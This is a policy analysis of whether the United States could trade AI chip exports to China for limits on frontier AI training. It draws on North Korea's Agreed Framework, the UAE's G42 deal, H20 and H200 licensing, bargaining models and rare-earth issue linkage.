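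Later researchers were less hopeful about rewards between rivals. Daniel Drezner, in *The Trouble with Carrots* (1999), argued that a government expecting future conflict hesitates to strengthen its opponent, and that both sides struggle to enforce the exchange. Such deals are easier between democracies or within international institutions. In *Hard Target* (2017), Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland concluded that inducements had limited effect on North Korea, whose leaders disliked any that required opening the economy. Beijing might react the same way to an offer that required foreign inspectors in its data centres.

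Rewards can also create moral hazard, because rewarding a country for stopping something dangerous gives that country and others watching a reason to start. If the United States rewarded China for limiting its largest training runs, another government might announce a frontier AI programme to be rewarded for stopping it. Belfield's agreement largely avoids this by offering chips to every country that meets the same standard, whether or not it has threatened anyone.

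### The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea

Under the Agreed Framework, signed in October 1994, the United States promised North Korea energy technology in exchange for verified limits on its nuclear programme. North Korea froze its plutonium-producing reactor, two larger reactors under construction and the plant that extracted plutonium from spent fuel. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, an international consortium would build two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

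The negotiators with North Korea used several of the ways of structuring a deal that are now being discussed for chips. North Korea received oil in instalments and was to get a safer version of the nuclear technology it wanted. The consortium would deliver key nuclear components only after North Korea had satisfied inspectors about its past plutonium production.

The freeze lasted eight years. Without it, the two larger reactors might have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But the United States fell behind on its commitments. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, shipments often arrived late, and workers poured the first concrete for the promised reactors only in August 2002. Two months later, American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, which the inspectors at the frozen plants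 could not detect. The consortium stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that had been kept in monitored storage at the site during the freeze, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

The inspections worked at the sites they covered, and the agreement gained several years. In an AI agreement, hidden chips and research on more efficient training would correspond to the uranium programme. North Korea could use the fuel rods as soon as it had expelled the inspectors, and a country could do the same with chips in monitored sites. There would also be less time to respond under an AI agreement, because a large training run can take only months, while building a bomb programme takes years.

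### Conditions on chips for the United Arab Emirates

The US government has already traded chip access for concessions in the Gulf. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms. In 2023 the US government began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), partly because it feared the chips would reach China. That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

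In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under an agreement on security practices that the two companies had developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The UAE promised in May 2025 to align its national security rules with American ones and protect US technology from diversion, as part of a deal for a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

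A foreign company therefore changed suppliers, sold investments and accepted outside supervision in exchange for access to chips. The UAE wanted American chips badly, had no chip industry of its own and was already a US security partner. It also gave up relatively little, because Washington asked it to keep its distance from China and guard the chips but did not ask it to limit the models it trained. The case is good evidence that conditional access can work for countries like the UAE, some of which would have to join a wider AI agreement. It is much weaker evidence about China, which would be giving up part of its own AI programme to a rival.

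### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that they made little progress because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Both governments called the meeting "constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the official AI talks did not resume for more than two years.

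Neither government's account of the May 2026 summit in Beijing supports some news aggregators' reports that Trump and Xi signed an AI pact there. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Four days after the summit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the leaders had discussed AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

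The two governments gave the dialogue to their trade negotiators, which analysts at Fudan University had expected to shift the talks towards export controls. *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session during trade consultations in New York and Washington in September. The same officials could therefore discuss AI risks and chips together, but analysts told Li that the results did not yet address semiconductor controls.

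When Xi visited Washington later that week, the leaders endorsed the dialogue, planned another session for November and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), doesn't mention chips. The American fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same dialogue and channel but uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

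Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer. It says Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for closer communication about its risks, but mentions no joint commitment on military AI. Chips and export controls remained in dispute, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

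The public record from Geneva to Shenzhen contains no ceiling on training, no inspections and no exchange of chips for limits on AI. We can't tell from it whether China would accept such a bargain, because Washington has not publicly proposed one.

### Whether to trade chips for safety at all

Singer thinks the United States should do as it did in 2024 and reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Singer calls a broad bargain to end the AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable", and would rather have the two countries discuss how to test models for extreme risks, because both now have their own reasons to manage those risks. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests. If China would adopt stronger safety measures anyway, the United States would not need to ease chip controls to get them.

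Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, adds that a government that treats AI safety as a concession will work on it half-heartedly, and that such work is unlikely to be good because the problem is complex and keeps changing. Sheehan would walk away from the dialogue if Chinese officials wanted only to bargain over chips, and argues that the two countries should instead pursue "AI safety in parallel", each acting for its own reasons while sharing methods and learning what the other is doing.

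These arguments are strong against offering chips for safety research or testing, where quality matters and outsiders can't easily judge it, but weaker against offering them for a ceiling on training runs. Inspectors can check a ceiling without knowing whether the government sincerely believes in it, just as they could check that North Korea's reactor was shut down. A country also has less self-interested reason to stop a profitable training run than to test a model, particularly if its rival might continue. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. If governments came to want binding limits, they would need some way to compensate the side that gave up more.

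Beijing also objects that safety talks may be a way to hold China back. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had sought AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected it to tighten its controls further. Washington did tighten them in November. Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, has also said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that any limits Bessent proposed would also serve to protect that lead.

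Some Chinese specialists still see room for practical cooperation alongside competition, including the deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, who argues for it in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). If chips were exchanged for limits, the best answer to Beijing's fear would be to apply the same limits and inspections to both countries. A common ceiling on training runs would restrict the United States sooner, because it has about seven times as much computing power as China. A freeze on each country's total computing power would instead preserve the American lead. Beijing would therefore have good reason to insist on the common ceiling, and Washington could agree to it only by giving up some of the advantage that Bessent says it must keep.

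## China's self-reliance policy and what Beijing would still want

An offer of chips can fail even when Chinese companies want them, because Beijing controls what they may import. Companies judge a chip by what it does for their models, but the government also considers how buying it would affect China's own chip industry and what would happen if Washington later cut off the supply. Since mid-2025, Chinese officials have discouraged or restricted purchases of two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, that the US government had agreed to license.

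The bargaining model needs one more term to allow for this. Let $D$ be the harm that a government expects from depending on the supplier. It accepts the offer if

$$V - D - C \ge O$$

As before, access is worth 100 to a government and its outside option is worth 30. If the government puts the harm from dependence, $D$, at 50, the greatest burden it will accept from limits falls from 70 to 20. If it puts $D$ at 80, it will refuse the chips even with no limits attached, because they would be worth only 20 to it, less than the outside option. $D$ can also be negative, as it might be for a machine that lets the buyer make its own chips.

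### Why Beijing treats dependence as a danger

In a speech on internet policy in April 2016, Xi Jinping called China's reliance on others for core technology its greatest hidden danger. On this view, even a steady supply of American chips is a vulnerability, because Washington can cut it off. In 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. Two years later, US export rules cut Huawei off from the chipmaker TSMC. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, explaining why the US would again allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* later reported, from unnamed sources, that the remark had offended senior Chinese leaders and led officials to discourage purchases of the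 chip.

The policy is much older than these disputes. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan from 2015, aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. For the five-year plan covering 2026 to 2030, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies, including integrated circuits. Xi had told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should build AI on hardware and software under its own control, a goal that no number of American chips would meet.

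The state backs the policy with money and guaranteed customers. Its main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, invests in chipmakers and their suppliers. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $100 billion in all. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that new data centres with any state funding had to use domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, which consume more power for the same work.

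### The H20: official warnings and vanishing orders

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The internet regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to carry location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. An AI agreement that relied on chips reporting their location would therefore face an objection Beijing has already raised.

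The summons is on the public record, but accounts of what officials told buyers come only from unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with these reports. Its H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October. Nvidia attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and Chinese competition.

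### The H200: licensed in Washington, restricted in Beijing

Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. BIS began considering applications case by case in January. Washington was also rationing the chips. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips requested for companies with Chinese ties, according to congressional figures in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

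Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that exports of the chip to China remained "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Sales then picked up. In the quarter to October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the shipments had stopped but gave no reason. Three days later Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and said China's own chips were probably many years behind, AsiaOne reported.

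Reporting on Beijing's role relies mostly on unnamed sources. Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 could not enter the country, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch. In July a source told Feng (2026, *Game-changer?*) that selected companies, including Alibaba, would be able to buy limited numbers but would have to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries in August. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). For most of the licensed chips that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

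*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. Another source said several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. It also cites a July report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, less than a quarter of the number Washington had licensed by May.

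The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, sales of $2.4 billion would cover only about 80,000 chips. Nvidia or its partners might still own most of the stockpile, buyers outside China might have paid for it, or the sources might be wrong. If the sources are right, Beijing is holding back enough chips to add about 60% to the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, counting an H200 as about one H100-equivalent.

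### What companies want and what the state wants

Chinese companies' other orders suggest that they still want American chips, though Bessent's remark could be read to mean they have lost interest. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, priced at over $35 billion, according to unnamed sources in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia designed the card for workstations, and US rules allow its sale to China. One source said buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they requested, so some had probably inflated their orders. Even a tenth of the orders would be worth $3.5 billion, more than Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October.

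Companies are also reluctant to abandon CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, because their engineers have built models and tools around it. One researcher estimated that moving an established operation to Huawei's chips would add at least 50% to a project's time and cost, according to *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026).

The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing made clearer how much the companies still depend on Nvidia. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, warned that losing overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said publicly that the rule "sets everyone back in China." Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027,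 and unnamed sources said it might move up to half its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. But one source also expected Tencent's total spending to fall, which suggests it can't simply replace the lost chips with Chinese ones.

Chinese chipmakers gain customers from the same restrictions. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Huawei admitted in September that it couldn't make enough AI chips to meet demand, so it probably loses few sales to imported Nvidia chips today. The greater risk to Huawei is that developers with plenty of Nvidia chips will never learn Huawei's software, and won't switch when Huawei has more chips to sell.

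The two groups overlap, because the big AI companies also have chip businesses. Alibaba designs chips through its T-Head unit, Tencent backs the chipmaker Enflame, and ByteDance is developing its own. These companies would like more Nvidia chips now, but they stand to profit from a protected domestic market later.

The Chinese state wants both leading AI models and an independent chip industry, but in the short run pursuing either goal hinders the other. An AI agreement would be with the state, so American negotiators can't measure their leverage by how many chips companies such as Tencent order. That demand gives them leverage to the extent that Chinese leaders fear falling behind in AI more than they fear depending on foreign chips.

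### Refusal, bargaining or rationing

If Beijing had decided to refuse American chips for good, it would have had little reason to let companies import 10,000 at a time, and less reason to protest when Washington restricted rented computing. Permanent refusal better describes the policy's goal once Chinese chips are good and plentiful enough.

Chinese officials might instead have been turning chips down to get better ones. The timing partly fits. They discouraged H20 purchases in August 2025, the same month they reportedly asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, and Trump offered the much stronger H200 that December. But Beijing then restricted the H200 too, and it hasn't publicly said what product or terms would satisfy it, so it is unclear what the later restrictions were meant to gain.

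Rationing explains more of the record. The analysts Feng cites call the limited approvals a "middle-ground solution" to ease the shortage of chips for training while domestic chipmakers catch up. In the model, the first 100,000 imported chips have a high $V$ and a low $D$ because they are used for work that Chinese chips do badly. Later imports increasingly replace Chinese chips, so officials can sensibly admit the first batch and leave the rest in Hong Kong.

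EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* summarises a similar argument by Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Smith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China gets 18% of its AI computing capacity from US chips bought legally, 22% from smuggled chips and 23% from overseas rentals. He doubts that smuggling on this scale happens against the Communist Party's wishes, and the *New York Times* has reported that China's Ministry of State Security helped companies obtain smuggled chips. If he is right, the state wants the hardware more than its import restrictions suggest. Smith favours closing the remaining routes, but his evidence would also support the view that Beijing would make concessions to keep them open.

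Beijing reportedly wants companies to use Chinese chips for inference and to import H200s for training. This rationing creates a problem for any deal that limits large training runs and offers China chips for inference, because Beijing would be most willing to import American chips for training, which the deal would restrict.

### What Beijing might still accept, in order of value

Neither government has published a list of what China would want in return for limits on AI, so any ranking is an inference. HBM probably comes first. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the United States to ease HBM controls as part of a trade deal. Chinese memory makers can't yet supply enough HBM for the processors that Chinese companies design, so foreign HBM would let Huawei finish more of its own chips. It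 would also take customers from ChangXin Memory Technologies, the Chinese company trying to make HBM, so Beijing would probably ration HBM imports too. Washington has a strong reason to refuse, because the HBM would go into chips that no American company or inspector could trace. Foreign memory makers would lose little by complying with the controls, because Nvidia and other buyers already want more HBM than they can produce.

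Chipmaking equipment could be worth more to Beijing than HBM over ten years, but Beijing has less hope of getting it. An EUV machine from ASML would help Chinese plants make better chips for many years, so the US and Dutch governments would be very unwilling to allow the sale. ASML could withhold parts and maintenance after a violation, though the machine might run for some time without them. Imports would also take orders from Chinese toolmakers, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were already requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Letting Chinese designers order chips from foreign plants would meet part of the same need. TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders since the November rule, and Washington could allow those orders again without giving China a machine it could keep.

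Rented foreign computing ranks third. It does nothing to build a Chinese chip industry, but it gives Chinese companies the use of Nvidia's best chips without letting those chips into the home market. The day after the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. These protests are weak evidence of what Beijing wants on their own, since the Commerce Ministry had condemned an earlier tightening in similar terms in June, as Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) shows. The delays at Chinese AI companies are better evidence. Washington would hesitate to offer rented computing because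 these companies use it to train their leading models, and Beijing wouldn't want to rely on a service that Washington could switch off.

Removal from blacklists would probably be worth less, depending on the list. The Pentagon has identified Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as having ties to the Chinese military, yet BIS licensed 272,000 chips for the four of them. The Entity List matters more, because companies on it, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, need a licence to receive American goods. Taking them off would make parts and tools easier to buy and have political value in Beijing. Hu and Liu (2026), in *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings*, count such listings among the measures Washington uses to hold China back. But separate controls on advanced chips and equipment would still apply, and members of Congress would fiercely oppose removing Huawei from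 the list.

Assurance of supply ranks last on its own, but it would make everything else on offer more valuable. A ten-year supply promise would make dependence look less dangerous, but Washington is badly placed to give one. It reversed its H20 ban within about three months in 2025, and it restricted rented computing less than a year after opening H200 sales. A president also can't easily bind a successor or Congress. The promise would be more believable if it let China hold a reserve of chips, perhaps enough for two years, but a cutoff could then take up to two years to begin to hurt.

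## Trading chip access for concessions unrelated to AI

Washington reversed its policy on the H20 and H200 chips during a trade conflict in which it wanted rare-earth magnets, farm sales and revenue from China, not limits on AI. Making a concession on one subject depend on a concession on another is called issue linkage. It differs from a direct exchange such as Belfield's, in which a country gets chips by accepting limits on frontier AI. Both sides of that exchange concern AI, and the limits affect whether the sale is safe. Chips and soybeans have no such connection, and negotiators could settle each in a separate treaty.

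A side payment is money or some other benefit that a government gives purely to win consent, though some scholars also use the term for linkage. President Richard Nixon got Japan to restrict its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture under American occupation. This was linkage because the two governments were already negotiating over both subjects, whereas paying Japan to export less would have been a side payment.

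### How joining issues can create or destroy a deal

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, wrote that most of the well-known linkages of the 1970s looked like attempts by strong countries to extend their power from one issue to another. They offered a second reason to link issues, that both sides can gain. A government may refuse a concession that mainly helps the other side, yet accept it when it is paired with one that mainly helps itself. Each side then gives way on the issue it cares about less.

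Sebenius (1983) showed in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding or removing issues can create, enlarge or destroy a zone of possible agreement (the terms that both sides prefer to no deal). Suppose China wants chips and the United States wants rare earths. The table gives the value of each concession to each government, compared with no deal, in that government's own units.

| Concession | United States | China |
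|---|---|---|
| US sells chips | −30 | +50 |
| China sells rare earths | +50 | −30 |
| Both sales | +20 | +20 |
| China limits its AI development | +60 | −40 |
| Both sales and the limits | +80 | −20 |

Neither government would make its sale alone, because it would lose 30, but the two sales together leave each government 20 better off. If American negotiators then insist on adding AI limits, China would end up 20 worse off than with no deal, because the chips aren't worth enough to China to make up for both concessions. It would refuse the whole package, and the United States would lose the rare earths too. Trading the chips for AI limits alone would have left the United States 30 ahead and China 10 ahead.

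Another concession could make the larger package worthwhile for both countries. If the United States also cut tariffs, and lost 20 by doing so while China gained 30, the United States would still be 60 ahead and China would be 10 ahead. Sebenius cautions that real packages are harder to assemble than this, because they take more information and negotiation, and the issues can affect one another in unexpected ways.

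### Evidence that linkage works

The best evidence from trade concerns farm goods, which rich countries protect heavily. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001) studied 267 cases between 1970 and 1999 in which the United States negotiated with Japan or Europe over barriers to a farm product. Davis scored the linkage in each negotiation from 0, for talks about farm goods alone, to 3, for talks that tied farm and industrial goods into a single package, and classed each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation. In the 153 Japanese cases, going from no linkage to the strongest kind raised the likelihood of major liberalisation by 70 percent, holding other factors constant. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) reports that linkage encouraged liberalisation in Europe too.

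Davis explains the result by who lobbies. Industrial exporters normally have no reason to oppose farmers, but in an all-or-nothing package they can't gain access to foreign markets unless the farmers give way. In December 1991 the head of the GATT, then the world trade body, proposed that countries settle every sector jointly. Japan's export association endorsed the draft at once, and two years later Japan ended its ban on rice imports. At looser Asia-Pacific talks in 1998, Japanese business stayed largely silent and Japan conceded nothing on fish.

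Security agreements are closer to the case of AI. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast, 2012) used diplomatic histories to find European alliance negotiations that had failed, which earlier researchers had mostly ignored, and compared them with those that succeeded. Offering trade cooperation raised the chance of an alliance by 36 percentage points from 1860 to 1945, though the effect could be at most 23 points after allowing for offers that historians never recorded. Only 12 of the 308 negotiations in a wider collection, from 1815 onwards, included such an offer.

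Poast found that before 1860, when free-trade treaties were not yet a normal tool of diplomacy, trade offers seemed to make agreement less likely, though this result comes from even fewer cases. A linked concession presumably helps only if the other side values it, which is a problem for an offer of chips that Beijing would ration. In later work on what happens after signing, however, Poast found that states caught between two rivals suffered fewer invasions when their alliances had trade provisions.

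An AI agreement could draw on the political support that Davis describes. Boeing, American soybean farmers and Chinese exporters have no interest in training limits, but they would lobby for a package that opened markets. They would lobby for the limits only if they couldn't get the market access without them. The bargains that Washington and Beijing have struck since 2025 link their terms much more loosely.

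### What Washington got for its chip controls

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most countries, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had restricted sales of the H20. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers, and it named no concession that would lift the restriction.

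In Geneva on May 12, the two governments each agreed to cut tariffs by 115 percentage points. China also promised to suspend the other measures it had taken against the United States since the start of April, which American officials took to include the rare-earth licences. This exchange was explicit but did not include chips.

The truce began to break down within weeks. The US government warned companies around the world against using Huawei's Ascend chips, Chinese officials were slow to grant rare-earth licences, and Washington stopped sales of chip-design software to China. In London in June, negotiators agreed that China would approve rare-earth exports and the United States would lift the measures it had taken when the exports failed to arrive. Commerce Secretary Lutnick described this exchange publicly. Washington had therefore traded a technology control for rare-earth magnets, but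 it had imposed that control only a few weeks earlier.

The case of the H20 is less clear. American officials presented the July decision to reopen sales as part of the same bargain, but Beijing announced no concession in return. The claim that H20s were traded for magnets therefore rests on what American officials said afterward, though the timing is consistent with it.

In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the reopened sales. The deal explicitly tied the licences to the payment, but the money came from two American companies, and China conceded nothing. Members of Congress objected at once. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips."

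The largest exchange followed in October. At the end of September, BIS had issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of. On October 9, China announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign goods made with US technology. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On October 30, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and paused the dispute for a year. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and new port fees on Chinese ships, and halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China suspended its October rules and promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year.

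The White House published all of this as one bargain, explicitly linking the suspension of a security control to a trade deal. Washington did not license better chips in October, and Trump said he and Xi had not discussed Nvidia's Blackwell.

Trump approved the H200 five weeks later, in exchange for 25% of the proceeds. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers on December 1, 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50%. Huang had proposed 15% and then accepted 25%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. The stated price was again money from an American company. The approval may also have been a reward for the truce, but neither government has described it as one.

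A quarter of Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the three months to October 2026 would be $600 million, a small sum for the federal government, which spends that much in about 45 minutes. According to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, even that income has stopped for now, and Nvidia has left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its quarterly forecast.

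The 2026 summits produced more trade concessions but no published exchange involving chips. In Washington in September, the leaders extended the truce by two months and agreed to keep working towards tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The same announcements included the new channel for AI incidents, but neither government made it conditional on the trade measures.

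On November 9 both governments extended their suspensions. The Affiliates Rule is now on hold until January 10, 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China extended its pauses on tariffs, on port fees, and on export controls against 16 American entities (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). It also extended its pause on rare-earth export controls (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). A week later the US government restricted rented computing, apparently without having accepted any term of the truce that ruled this out.

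### Rare earths and the balance of threats

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, disk drives and guided missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes most of the magnets. It also produces 99% of primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips, and about 80% of natural graphite, according to The Straits Times. China had restricted rare-earth shipments before, in a 2010 dispute with Japan.

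China has restricted mineral exports in direct response to chip controls. In December 2024, a day after the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The same order imposed stricter checks on graphite, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China suspended these measures after the October 2025 truce.

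A cutoff of rare earths could do far more harm than the value of the trade suggests. The United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, much less than the price of a large data centre. But carmakers keep small stocks of magnets and can't finish a motor without them. In May 2025, a few weeks after China introduced its licences, Ford ran short of magnets and closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week. New mines and refineries take years to build. The Straits Times credits the Chinese controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

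Each government could therefore cut off supplies that the other could not quickly replace. Suppose a new chip control would benefit Washington by 20, but losing rare earths would harm it by 50. If Washington expects Beijing to retaliate by cutting off rare earths, it does better to suspend the control than to end up 30 worse off. Beijing likewise risks tariffs and the loss of chip-design software if it cuts off rare earths, and it gives foreign buyers a reason to finance mines elsewhere. A truce was better for both governments than carrying out their threats, even though neither trusted the other to keep it.

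This also explains why the truce settled so little. Each government kept its leverage and agreed only not to use it until a set date. Before the September summit, AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that Chinese export controls would return automatically when the truce ran out and could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. The column *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026) argues that both governments are preparing to win the next round and have not built the mutual assurances that might prevent it.

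China's minerals reduce the leverage that chips give the United States in an AI agreement. Before threatening to cut off chips after a violation, the United States would have to consider that China might withhold magnets in response. The minerals will reduce American leverage less if the United States finds other suppliers before China has enough chips of its own, and more if China gets enough chips first.

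### Whether linkage would help an AI agreement

One argument for linkage is that chips are a weak inducement, because Beijing worries about depending on American supply. Lower American tariffs don't raise that worry. In the example above, chip access alone was not enough to get Beijing to accept everything Washington wanted, and a tariff cut made the AI limits acceptable. Trade benefits would also give Washington more to withdraw after a violation, which matters if Chinese chips improve and a chip cutoff would do less harm.

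So far, though, linking chip access to other issues has mostly used up the leverage that chips provide. Washington has eased controls on chips, software and blacklisted companies' affiliates in return for magnets, soybeans, calmer trade relations and a share of Nvidia's revenue. None of these decisions brought a limit on AI. Cameron reports that Chinese companies now have licences for nearly 580,000 H200s, and Washington can't offer those licences again in exchange for limits. It could also trade access to Blackwell chips for revenue. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted a 25% fee on these chips, which are among the best things the United States could still offer in exchange for limits.

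The June bargain in London, and probably the October truce, can fairly be defended because the United States needed the magnets. American factories were running out of parts, and no AI agreement was under discussion in 2025. That defence doesn't apply to the H200 deal, for which Washington received only a fee it didn't need.

The revenue shares have also led critics to conclude that security controls are for sale. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang's testimony showed how far the administration had put national security "up for sale." If Beijing agrees with him, it will offer aircraft orders before it offers inspections. It may also expect purchases to get a penalty lifted. If China broke a training limit and Washington stopped chip shipments, a large soybean purchase in an election year might persuade Washington to resume them while the forbidden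 training run continued. The Dutch government gave up sales of chipmaking machines for the sake of security, and it would be reluctant to do so again if Washington might trade the security benefit for farm exports.

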